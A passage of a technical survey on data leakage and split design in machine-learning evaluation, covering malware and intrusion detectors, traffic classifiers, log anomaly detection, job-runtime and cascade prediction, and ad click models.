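The date that separates training data from test data can change which detector scores higher. When Chow and colleagues trained on apps from 2016 and tested on apps from 2017, Drebin scored 0.79 and DeepDrebin 0.52. With the split one year later, DeepDrebin scored 0.82 and Drebin 0.64. They recommend averaging the AUT over several splits and reporting how much it varies.

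The dates can also be wrong. Pendlebury and colleagues sorted apps by a creation date stored in each app's files, but an app may reach users long after that date. When Chow and colleagues sorted the apps by when AndroZoo collected them, the performance of all five detectors declined more during 2017 and early 2018, so the original dates had probably made the test too easy.

### Do some designs last longer?

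Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, tested six model designs on 858,859 apps spanning 2013 to 2025. They trained every model on apps from 2013 and used three descriptions of each app: its contents, its behaviour when running, and the pattern of calls between its functions. Using the apps' contents, all six designs had an F1 of about 0.9 on apps from 2014, but between 0.39 and 0.44 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and between 0.28 and 0.36 on apps from 2018 onwards. Testing only on apps from 2014 would have missed nearly all of this decline.

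AUC fell less than F1. For LightGBM, a design that uses a set of decision trees, AUC went from 0.98 in 2014 to 0.82 in 2016–2017 and 0.84 after that, while F1 went from 0.92 to 0.40 and then 0.36. The detector could still rank malware above harmless apps fairly well, so part of the fall in F1 may come from an alarm threshold that no longer suited the data, or from changes in the share of malware. Combining descriptions raised LightGBM's F1 on the latest apps to 0.48. Performance declined for every design, and scores varied so much between years that small differences between designs mean little.

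Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, found a clearer pattern outside malware, in school portraits, product reviews and scientific papers. Models that picked up small, highly distinctive details scored best on the period they were trained on and deteriorated fastest afterwards. Models made by adding a small part to an unchanged pretrained network started with lower scores and declined more slowly.

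Part of that stability may be leakage, however. A network pretrained on images from the web was almost certainly trained on modern photographs, even if researchers then train it further only on portraits from before 1950. The same doubt applies to *Moirae* (2026), a system of AI agents that examines running apps without any training on older ones. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while that of one conventional detector fell from 92% to 62%. If the model behind the agents learned from material published after 2021, which is likely for a system from 2026, the test apps were not newer than its training data.

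### Known families on later dates

Splitting the data by date keeps future malware out of training, but variants of the same family can still appear in both the training and test sets. The test then mixes recognising new variants of known families with detecting families absent from training. Chow and colleagues measure this mixture with family overlap, the share of test malware whose family also appears in training.

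Suppose that a detector catches 90% of malware from known families and 30% from new ones. With a family overlap of 80%, it catches 78% of all malware:

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$$

If the overlap falls to 40% the following year, the detector catches only 54%. It seems to have decayed, though it is exactly as good at each task as before.

Something like this happened in the data that Kan and colleagues used. In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023) trained one detector on the first six months of apps and a second on those apps plus half the apps from a later month, then tested both on the other half. They repeated this for every month, using the five largest families. Most of the drop came from the rise of two families, Dnotua and Airpush, which the first detector often missed and the second caught. Adding some later Dnotua apps to the original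 training data improved detection considerably, but adding newer harmless apps made little difference. Five years with different families on the rise could have produced a much steeper or gentler decline.

Known malware families also change over time, so new families are only part of the explanation. *AndroTruth* (2025) reports a test where models had to name an app's family, and the same families appeared before and after the cutoff date. Two models still did far worse than under a random split. A lack of training data probably caused some of this drop, since one model's accuracy was about 3% with a cutoff of 2020 or 2021 and 76% with a cutoff of 2022.

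Hendel's comparisons of drives and mortgages showed that date and identity need separate controls. A malware family can be treated as an entity in the same way as a drive or a mortgage. Researchers could remove some families from training, test on later apps, and report results for known and new families separately. This would measure how well a model detects new families without waiting for enough of them to appear.

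The result would depend on the family names, which researchers usually infer from antivirus companies' inconsistent labels. If two companies name the same family differently and the dataset treats the names as separate families, holding out one leaves near-copies of its apps in training. Removing duplicates doesn't solve this when researchers compare apps by a hash, a code calculated from the whole file, as Kamol and colleagues do. Changing a single byte gives an app a new hash, so a trivial variant counts as a different app.

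## Network traffic and system logs: choosing what to hold out

A piece of network traffic belongs to several groups at once, unlike an Android app, which belongs to one family. When Ana opens the budget on the firm's file server, her laptop and the server exchange perhaps fifty packets, which together form one flow. A capture is a file that records many flows, and the same laptop may appear in dozens of captures. A test can hold out packets, flows, captures or laptops, and this choice can greatly affect the score.

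*The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) reports that a model for classifying encrypted traffic had a macro-F1 (F1 averaged over classes) of 0.992 under the usual protocol and 0.567 when each capture stayed on one side of the split. A model given only the capture's identifier scored 0.983 under a random split and zero on new captures. But on a second dataset, a month of internet backbone traffic, the choice between random, date, client and session splits made no detectable difference.

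One shortcut, the server's name, still worked on every split of the second dataset. Browsers often send this name unencrypted, and using it alone gave a score of 0.967. *FlowCLIP* (2026) notes that many datasets take their labels from these names, in which case the name almost reveals the label.

### From packets to machines

Classifiers of encrypted traffic try to identify the application or website that produced it without reading the contents. In *Shortcut in Generalization*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used three public datasets to measure how much these classifiers benefit when the same flows and machines appear in both training and testing.

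They first varied the number of packets taken from each flow. With one packet per flow, splitting by packet and splitting by flow gave nearly the same score. With all the packets, splitting by packet scored 17.8 percentage points higher on the ISCXVPN dataset and 4.3 points higher on USTC-TFC. A laptop picks a temporary port number for each connection and numbers the data it sends from a random starting point. Either number almost identifies the flow, so packets from the same flow are easy to match.

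Keeping flows whole removes these clues, but a model can still recognize the machine. If all the recordings of an application come from one laptop, the model can use the laptop's address to identify the application in every new flow. The table compares a random split of flows with a split that tests only on flows started by new machines. YaTC and NetMamba are pretrained neural networks.

| Dataset | Model | Macro-F1, random flows | Macro-F1, new machines |
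|---|---|---|---|
| ISCXVPN | Linear | 50.2% | 18.9% |
| ISCXVPN | NetMamba | 72.6% | 23.6% |
| ISCXVPN | YaTC | 78.3% | 23.2% |
| USTC-TFC | Linear | 97.8% | 74.1% |
| USTC-TFC | NetMamba | 98.7% | 75.4% |
| USTC-TFC | YaTC | 99.1% | 75.2% |

On ISCXVPN, YaTC's lead over the linear model shrinks from 28 points to 4, so most of the original lead probably came from recognising machines better.

Some of the drop could also come from having fewer machines to learn from. Yu and colleagues therefore varied the share of source addresses that appeared in both the training and test sets, from none to all, and kept the rest of the procedure fixed. Accuracy rose by about 33 points for a linear model and 32 for ET-BERT, another pretrained network. When they masked the addresses, ports and other identifiers, accuracy rose by only about 8 points. These identifiers seem to account for most of the advantage,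 but something else in the packets apparently still identified the machine.

Removing one suspect field at a time can miss a shortcut like this. On ISCXVPN, a model given only the destination port lost 48 points when the data was split by flow instead of by packet, so the port was clearly helping it recognise flows. Yet removing the port from the full model and retraining lowered performance by only 0.1 points, presumably because other fields contain the same information.

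### Changing a field only at test time

A quicker check is to leave the model alone and alter a field in the test data, for example by replacing every IP address with zeros. If the score falls, it is tempting to conclude that the model relied on addresses. But the model has never encountered a packet without an address, and the unfamiliar input could confuse it even if it could do the task perfectly well without addresses. Yu and colleagues separated these effects by also training new models on data with the addresses zeroed:

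| Model and dataset | Original | Zeros in testing only | Zeros in training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| YaTC, USTC-TFC | 99.4% | 88.4% | 99.5% |
| NetMamba, USTC-TFC | 99.4% | 86.4% | 99.4% |
| ET-BERT, CSTNET-TLS 1.3 | 82.4% | 4.3% | 35.3% |

NetMamba lost 13 points and regained all of them after retraining, while ET-BERT lost 78 and regained 31. ET-BERT may not have regained the other 47 because nothing else in the packets replaces the addresses, or because its pretraining doesn't suit packets without them.

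Yu and colleagues conclude that the losses of YaTC and NetMamba largely reflect the unfamiliar input. This seems too strong, because the original models may well have relied on addresses, and the retrained ones may have learned to recognise the same machines by other means. The retrained models scored over 99%, which is close to the scores for random flows and far above the 75% for new machines, so the same machines probably appeared in both the training and test data.

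A better check might be to replace the address in each test flow with that of another machine from the training data. If the model then switched its prediction to the application usually recorded on that other machine, it would be relying on the address.

### New captures, same attacker

*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* holds out whole captures instead. Its data contain 3.6 million flows from a test network of connected devices, including 126 captures made during seven types of attack. For each type, the researchers put 80% of the captures in training and 20% in testing, and repeated this with three random seeds. They trained two tree-based models, a neural network and a linear model on each of four sets of features. They also ran a random split of flows, but only for one of the tree-based models, LightGBM:

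| Features | Macro-F1, new captures | Macro-F1, random flows | Recall, new captures | Recall, random flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 88.4% | 88.0% | 80.6% | 93.5% |
| Without addresses (69) | 88.1% | 88.0% | 79.7% | 93.7% |
| Traffic behaviour only (55) | 92.6% | 88.7% | 89.3% | 94.5% |
| Behaviour and timestamps (61) | 99.3% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.4% |

The random split raised recall by up to 14 points, which the study attributes to flows from the same capture appearing in both the training and test sets. Macro-F1 didn't rise, because false alarms increased too. With behaviour features, precision was 87% on new captures and 73% on randomly held-out flows.

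However, the recall gap for behaviour features seems to arise because the held-out captures contained a larger share of difficult attacks. On new captures, LightGBM detected over 99.9% of the flows in three types of attack, but only 36% of those in ARP spoofing, where an attacker secretly relays traffic between devices. Weighting the recall for each type by that type's share of all attack flows in the dataset gives 94.4%, almost exactly the random split's figure, so the detector was apparently about as good under both splits. The mix of attacks may also partly explain the gaps for the other feature sets.

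Removing features gives better evidence of shortcuts. Removing addresses alone barely changed the macro-F1, even though one machine produced 99.5% of the attack flows outside ARP spoofing and its address could have been a shortcut. When the researchers also removed port numbers and application details, the score rose by less than one point on random flows but by more than four on new captures. The extra features seem to have misled the model on new captures, although scores varied between seeds by more than this gain.

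LightGBM caught 28% of DNS beaconing with all 75 features and none with only the behavioural ones. In DNS beaconing, an infected device contacts its controller through ordinary-looking lookups of website names. The study's explanation is that the model had memorised the attacker's address, but the comparison also removes the ports and application details, so it doesn't show which feature was responsible.

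Timestamps were the strongest shortcut. Each type of attack was recorded in its own period, so adding timestamps raised LightGBM's recall on ARP spoofing from 36% to 99.5%, even on new captures. Recording attacks this way breaks the rule from malware research that harmless and malicious examples should cover the same dates. The linear model gained nothing from timestamps because it can't isolate several separate periods.

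The only remedy is to remove the features that reveal the attacking machine or the period, because no other split of this dataset would solve the problem. Holding out the machine would remove nearly all attacks other than ARP spoofing from training, and holding out a period would remove an entire type of attack.

### When holding something out makes it look suspicious

Some intrusion detectors read a provenance graph, which records the programs running on a computer, the files they use and the network connections they open. These detectors usually train on normal activity and flag whatever looks different. This creates a problem for entity holdouts, because a detector can flag a program just because that program was left out of training.

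Suppose the firm's web server runs normally from Monday to Wednesday, and an intruder takes it over on Thursday. The researchers' list of attack programs includes the server but not the time of the takeover. If they remove everything on the list from the training data, the detector has no data on the server before Thursday and flags it as unfamiliar. This counts as a success, but a detector in real use would have had three days of the server's normal activity to learn from, and might have missed the attack.

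Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, warn that removing a program from the training data makes it "artificially novel" and inflates its score. They leave such programs in and hold out only a later period. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, inspected the released code of nine detectors and found that one, MAGIC, does drop training events that involve labelled attack entities. It also trains on events from after the test period. It is unclear how much either practice raised MAGIC's scores.

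Novelty alone can be a strong signal of an attack. Guerra and colleagues tested an allowlist that flags any program whose name or path was absent from the training data. At the chosen alarm thresholds, it had a higher F1 than all four learned detectors on each of four datasets, although most of the scores were very low. On the Theia dataset, it caught 40 of the 67 attack processes, with 186 false alarms, and missed the other 27 because their names and paths appeared in the training data. If the researchers had deleted every training record with those names and paths, the allowlist would have caught all 67 without having learned anything about attacks.

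The problem comes from using attack labels to decide what to remove. Google instead holds out users and files by a formula that ignores whether they are suspicious, and validates only on events with at least one new user or file. Real and mismatched pairs therefore contain new users and files about equally often. If the three cells (new user, new file, or both) are the same size, a detector that only counted new users and files would have an AUC of 14/27, or about 0.52. But if a company removed random programs and then tested the detector on all activity, many harmless programs would look new, and the false alarms could make the score too low.

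### Does describing new things through familiar ones help?

Facade (Kantchelian and colleagues) describes a new file by its known readers, so the file isn't suspicious just because it was missing from training. This answers much of the objection that holding out data makes ordinary events look new. But deleting the held-out usernames also leaves some files described by only a few names, which could itself look unusual. A company could check by training one model with a user's events and another without them, then comparing their suspicion scores for that user's later harmless events. If the model trained without the user gives much higher scores, the holdout is making those events look unusual.

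The parts of the description also have to be familiar from the training data. In one of Moon and colleagues' tests, most of the false alarms were network connections absent from training. *PIDSMaker* (2026), which describes a shared framework for testing such detectors, warns that rare but harmless events such as software updates often get high scores too.

Earlier work on software logs gives some evidence that models handle new messages better when they can recognize familiar parts. *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (2022) compared a random split with a split by date on logs from a supercomputer. DeepLog, which treats every unseen type of message as an anomaly, had an F1 of 0.927 on the random split and 0.426 on the split by date. The share of harmless hours that it flagged rose from 1% to 56%. LogRobust represents messages by the meanings of their words, so a new message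 can resemble an old one with similar wording. Its F1 fell only from 0.981 to 0.967. But LogRobust also learned from labelled anomalies, which DeepLog did not. PLELog, which uses word meanings with less supervision, fell from 0.949 to 0.744, so the use of word meanings probably explains only part of LogRobust's advantage.

A year later, *Log-based Anomaly Detection of Enterprise Software* (Wijesinghe and Hemmati, 2023) found more mixed results, using the same amount of training data under both splits. On logs from HDFS, a file-storage system, all the models did worse under the date split, but the best one, LogBERT, fell only from 87.5% to 85.5%. These logs cover just 39 hours, which leaves little time for anything to change. On two months of logs from a company's online service, LogBERT did much worse under the date split, while LogAnomaly rose from 70.3% to 77.2%. Wijesinghe and Hemmati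 suggest that even a small set of past logs was enough to train LogAnomaly. That could explain why its score didn't fall, but not why it rose. The two splits had different test sets, so the later logs may have been easier.

Unfamiliarity can also be real evidence of an attack. A program that nobody at the firm has ever run is more suspicious than a new document, and describing the program only by its familiar parts could hide the fact that it is new.

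### A procedure for choosing the unit

These cases suggest the following steps:

1. **Decide what will be new in use.** For a network detector, this could be new flows from known laptops, new laptops, or a whole new office.
2. **List the groups that each record belongs to.** Under each possible split, count how many test records belong to a group that also appears in training. Yu and colleagues recommend reporting this overlap, because a name such as "flow-level split" doesn't reveal it.
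3. **Train a simple model on each group's identifier alone.** If the capture number or address predicts the label under the proposed split, the full model may be using it too.
4. **Hold out the largest group that will be new in use.** Holding out a laptop also holds out its flows and packets. But one attacker can appear in many captures, so holding out captures may still leave the attacker on both sides. If holding out both isn't possible, remove the features that identify the attacker.
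5. **Choose the held-out groups without using attack labels.** For an anomaly detector, also check whether harmless activity gets higher scores just because its group was held out.
6. **Split the data before processing it.** Some detectors group consecutive flows into windows. If each window has 20 flows and a new one starts every five, neighbouring windows share 15 flows, which can end up on both sides of the split. *ST-GAT* (2026) avoids this with windows that don't overlap, and uses only training data to scale and select its features.
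7. **Keep enough harmless validation data to set the alarm threshold.** Many provenance detectors use the highest harmless validation score as the threshold. If harmless validation and test scores follow the same distribution, the expected number of false alarms is $N_{\text{test}}/(N_{\text{val}}+1)$. With 100,000 harmless test records, that means 10 false alarms for 9,999 validation records, but 1,000 for 99. In one of Moon and colleagues' tests, shrinking the validation set raised the median number of false alarms from 2 to 464.
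8. **Report each type of attack separately, and don't force a split that the data can't support.** *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026), a proposal without results, gives the second piece of advice. It also suggests separate tests by time, device and attack session where possible.

For the data on connected devices, this would mean holding out captures and removing addresses and timestamps. The results could show how well a detector recognises each type of attack in a new capture. They would provide little evidence of how well it recognises attacks by new attackers, because one machine carried out nearly all the attacks other than ARP spoofing.

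## Computing jobs, reposts and ad clicks: services whose users keep returning

On a shared supercomputer, most jobs come from people who have already submitted many others. *Evaluating Runtime Prediction and Conservative Walltime Policies in HPC Systems* (Romero-Ugalde, Faqir-Rhazoui and colleagues, 2026) uses logs in which the supercomputer Fugaku ran 24 million jobs for 3,457 users in about three years, and Eagle ran 11 million jobs for 936 users in a little over four. Validating a model only on new users would measure its performance on a small part of the jobs it would handle.

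Another option is to keep the known users and split only by date, but most research on recommender systems doesn't do this. Mancino and colleagues found random splits in 57% of 1,497 paper-dataset pairs and splits by time in 27%. About half of the splits by time hold out each user's last event instead of using one cutoff date for everyone. If Ana's last event is on Tuesday and Ben's is on Thursday, the model trains on Ben's events from Wednesday and is then tested on Ana's event from Tuesday.

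### How long a job will run

A scheduler that knows how long each job will take can keep short jobs from waiting behind long ones. Shafin and Ahmed (2026), in *Leakage-Safe and Scheduler-Aware Machine Learning for Grid Job Runtime Prediction*, tried to predict this for 347,611 jobs on AuverGrid, a group of computing clusters in the Auvergne region of France. Their models received only what the grid knows when someone submits a job:

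- the time of submission
- the processors, memory and running time that the user requests
- identifiers for the user, group, program, queue and site

They left out the waiting time, the final status, and the processor time and memory the job actually used, because none of these exist yet when the scheduler has to decide.

The table gives the best model's R² (the share of variation explained) and average error in each test:

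| Test jobs | Best model | R² | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nearest neighbours | 0.700 | 2.1 hours |
| Latest 20% | CatBoost | 0.239 | 7.5 hours |
| New users | Gradient boosting | 0.133 | 6.6 hours |
| New programs | Nearest neighbours | 0.207 | 4.9 hours |

Nearest neighbours predicts a job's length from the most similar training jobs. Under a random split, these probably include jobs that the same person submitted at about the same time. CatBoost is a decision-tree method that handles categories such as usernames well. The rows cover different jobs, so they don't show whether new users are harder to predict than later dates. Predictions for new users have a lower R² but also a smaller average error.

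Two simple rules help explain the high random-split score. One predicts the median length of the user's earlier jobs, and the other predicts a running average that gives more weight to the latest ones. Under the random split, the median had an R² of 0.131 and the running average 0.638, so knowing what a user ran just before helps much more than only knowing who the user is. On the latest 20% of jobs, the median fell to 0.064 and the running average to −0.157, which is worse than always predicting the mean job length.

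Part of that fall occurs because each user's history in the dated test stops at the cut and gets older as the test period goes on, whereas a live system could update the average whenever a job finished. But 0.638 is higher than a live system could achieve, because the rule counts every job submitted earlier, including those still running. Suppose Ana submits ten similar jobs at nine o'clock and each runs for five hours. A random split puts about eight of them in training, and the rule predicts the others from running times that nobody will know until two o'clock. *TARE* (2026), another study of job runtimes, avoids both problems by moving the cut forward one day at a time. It trains on jobs that finished in the previous 100 days and tests on jobs submitted during the next day.

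Identifiers still helped prediction on later dates. CatBoost's R² was 0.126 with the identifiers alone, −0.031 with the requested resources alone and 0.129 with both. Adding the submission time raised it to 0.239, although the time alone was useless. This may be because a decision tree treats all dates after the cut like the last days of training, so the time helps it favour each user's most recent habits.

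An R² of 0.239, though much lower than 0.700, may still be good enough to be useful. In a single-server simulation, running jobs from shortest to longest predicted time cut the average wait by 51% compared with running them in order of arrival. Perfect predictions would have cut it by 76%. The simulation leaves out most of what a real scheduler has to deal with, and the data come from only one grid.

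### Keeping known users in the test

Romero-Ugalde and colleagues also move the cut forward one day at a time, training on the previous 30 days. They report results for all of the next day's jobs and, separately, for jobs whose description exactly matches that of a job in the training data. On Fugaku, the R² was 0.57 for all jobs and 0.67 for matching jobs. On Eagle, the R² was 0.26 for all jobs and 0.55 for matching jobs, with average errors of 99 and 42 minutes.

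This works as a partial holdout. It removes nothing from training, and new jobs appear in the test as often as they do in use, so the overall score isn't too low, as it can be with a full entity holdout. But the familiar jobs may also be easier. A job that someone runs every morning could have a predictable length even for a model that hadn't been trained on it, so the difference between the scores on familiar and new jobs doesn't measure how much the model relies on a shortcut.

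The operators can use the same distinction when the system is running. Users usually request far more time than they need, so the system proposes a shorter limit, and the machine stops any job that exceeds it. Multiplying the predicted time of unfamiliar jobs by 1.5 before setting the limit reduced the share of jobs stopped early on Eagle from 1.03% to 0.58%. It also reduced the share of excess time that the system recovered from 32% to 26%.

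To check for shortcuts as well, the operators could remove a small share of users from training. On Fugaku, 5% would be about 170 people, and leaving them out would remove about 5% of the training data, because each job has only one user. The operators could then test two models on these users' later jobs, one trained with their earlier jobs and one without. The gap between the two models' scores estimates how much worse the predictions will be for newcomers. It doesn't mean the first model's score is inflated for returning users, because the system will have their history. On Eagle, 5% would be only 47 people, so the estimate would be much less certain.

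### How posts and papers spread

*From Leakage to Fidelity* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2027) compares three data splits for predicting how much a cascade will grow. A cascade is a post with all its reposts, or a paper with all its citations. The data cover hashtags on Twitter, posts on the Chinese network Weibo, papers in the journals of the American Physical Society (APS), and product promotions on the shopping site Taobao (the Taoke dataset).

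The "random cascade" split randomly assigns whole cascades to training or testing. The "full temporal" split divides the dataset's time span into four equal windows. The model learns to predict growth in window 2 from activity in window 1, and is tested on predicting growth in window 4 from activity in window 3. The "inductive user" split uses the same windows but allows no user to appear in both training and testing.

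| Split | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Random cascade | The same post on both sides | The same users and dates on both sides |
| Full temporal | Training on later dates | The same users, and posts that are still active |
| Inductive user | Training on later dates or on the test users | Posts that are still active |

The next table shows the share of users that training and testing had in common, and the median error of the seven models that Peng and colleagues tested (mean squared error on a logarithmic scale, so lower is better):

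| Dataset | Shared users, random | Shared users, temporal | Error, random | Error, temporal | Error, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 25.7% | 28.5% | 1.30 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Weibo | 17.0% | 20.9% | 1.79 | 1.88 | 1.79 |
| APS | 7.2% | 17.5% | 1.36 | 2.52 | 1.84 |
| Taoke | 79.9% | 63.3% | 4.30 | 3.43 | 1.77 |

On the physics papers, all seven models did worse under the temporal split, with errors 38% to 151% higher. On Twitter, six of the seven did slightly better. On each of Weibo and Taoke, three models did worse and four did better.

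The physics papers may stand out because their windows are so long. Each lasts five years, so the test comes ten years after the training period. That gap is four days on Twitter, two days on Taoke and two hours on Weibo, which leaves much less time for anything to change. Familiar users can't explain the difference, because the physics dataset had the smallest share of them under the random split, and the temporal split more than doubled that share.

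The task also differs between the two splits. The random split tracks every paper from publication, while the temporal split covers a fixed five-year window in which some papers are new and others are long past their peak. Some of the extra error may therefore come from a harder task rather than from leakage.

The errors for new users are even harder to interpret. On the physics papers, six of the seven models did better on new users than under the temporal split that allows known users. Having less information about users shouldn't improve the predictions, so the test on new users probably contains easier cascades. Peng and colleagues recommend the temporal split as the main test because users return, and they treat the test on new users as a stress test.

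### Ad clicks, and a gap that depends on the day

Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, used 40 million ad impressions (an ad shown once to one person) from ten days in October 2014 to study three models that predict clicks. Liu trained one version of each model on a random sample from all ten days and another on five consecutive days, then tested the second version on the days that followed.

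The random split gave all three models an AUC about 0.014 higher than a test on October 26 did. Liu then moved the training period forward by one day and tested on October 27, and the difference was between −0.0009 and +0.0008. A researcher who had tested only on October 27 could have concluded that the random split was harmless. Two and three days further on, the random split again gave a higher AUC, by 0.009 to 0.019.

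Differences in training set size may account for some of this. The random version had 20% more training data than the version tested on October 26, but only 1% more than the one tested on October 27. The days also differ in difficulty, and the random test mixes all ten. Liu varied only the dates, so the same sites, apps and devices could appear in both the training and test data. Another advertising study, *The Privacy-Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization* (2026), holds out people but not later dates.

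AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, but an advertiser also needs the probabilities to be right, because it typically bids the chance of a click multiplied by what a click is worth. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that people click on about 100 of every 1,000 ads to which it gives a 10% chance. Halving every prediction would leave the AUC unchanged and halve every bid. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts the predictions into bins and averages the gap between prediction and reality:

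$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar p_b - \bar y_b \rvert$$

Here $n$ is the total number of predictions, $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$, $\bar p_b$ is the average prediction in that bin, and $\bar y_b$ is the share of its ads that people clicked. If 800 ads have an average prediction of 10% and a click rate of 12%, and 200 ads have an average prediction of 30% and a click rate of 25%, the error is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.026.

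For logistic regression, the simplest of Liu's models, the calibration error was 0.0051 under the random split, 0.0092 on October 26 and 0.0097 on October 27. The random split therefore understated the error by almost half on both days, including the day when the AUCs agreed. The result for October 26 held up when Liu repeated the training with different random seeds. For the two neural networks, the gap on that day varied too much between seeds for Liu to draw a conclusion.

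These errors are small in absolute terms. Liu also tried correcting the probabilities with the most recent clicks. In a simulated auction, this changed profit by at most about 0.25%, and sometimes reduced it.

### A study in which new people made little difference

In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), 120 people watched a robot arm move objects and could stop it and correct its path. Six models learned from 876 corrections to infer where the person wanted the arm to go and to forecast when they would step in. Wang and Fitzgerald tested each model on randomly chosen corrections and on corrections by people who were not in the training data.

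In ten of the twelve comparisons, the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the other two, the models did worse on new people. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, two or more would come out significant about 12% of the time, so these two results may be due to chance.

A lack of familiar people in the random test doesn't explain the result. The average participant made about seven corrections, and 60% of all corrections went into training. If one of a person's seven corrections is in the test and the other six are assigned at random, the chance that none of those six is in training is $0.4^6$, or about 0.4%.

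The features seem a better explanation. They describe the robot's movement, such as its distance from the goal and how directly it is heading there, and contain nothing about the person watching. A model could still recognise someone by how they usually correct the arm, but seven corrections give it little to learn from.

### Reading a small gap

The gap between a random split and a stricter one can be small even when the effect is large, if the stricter test is easier. If familiar days raise the AUC by 0.014 and the later day is easier by the same amount, the two scores will be equal. Testing both versions of the model on the same events, as Hendel did with patients and drives, removes this problem.

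If the gap is still small, the model may have no identity signal to use, either because the records don't reveal whose they are or because knowing the person doesn't help predict the outcome. A username-only baseline can test the second reason. If that reason is correct, the baseline should do no better than guessing, even under a random split.

If the username alone does predict the outcome, a small gap may mean that the features describe what matters about each person well enough that the name adds nothing. For an employee, a job and a set of colleagues might be enough. To check, the engineers can add the username to the full model. If the score then rises for known users but not for new ones, the original features were keeping the model from relying on identity.

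The test may also include too few people to detect a drop in accuracy. Suppose a model's accuracy varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 36 people, about as many as Wang and Fitzgerald's 30% share would contain, the average has a standard error of 10/√36, or 1.7 points, and a 95% interval of about 3.3 points either way. A real drop of two or three points could easily go unnoticed. Testing 400 people would narrow the interval to about one point either way.
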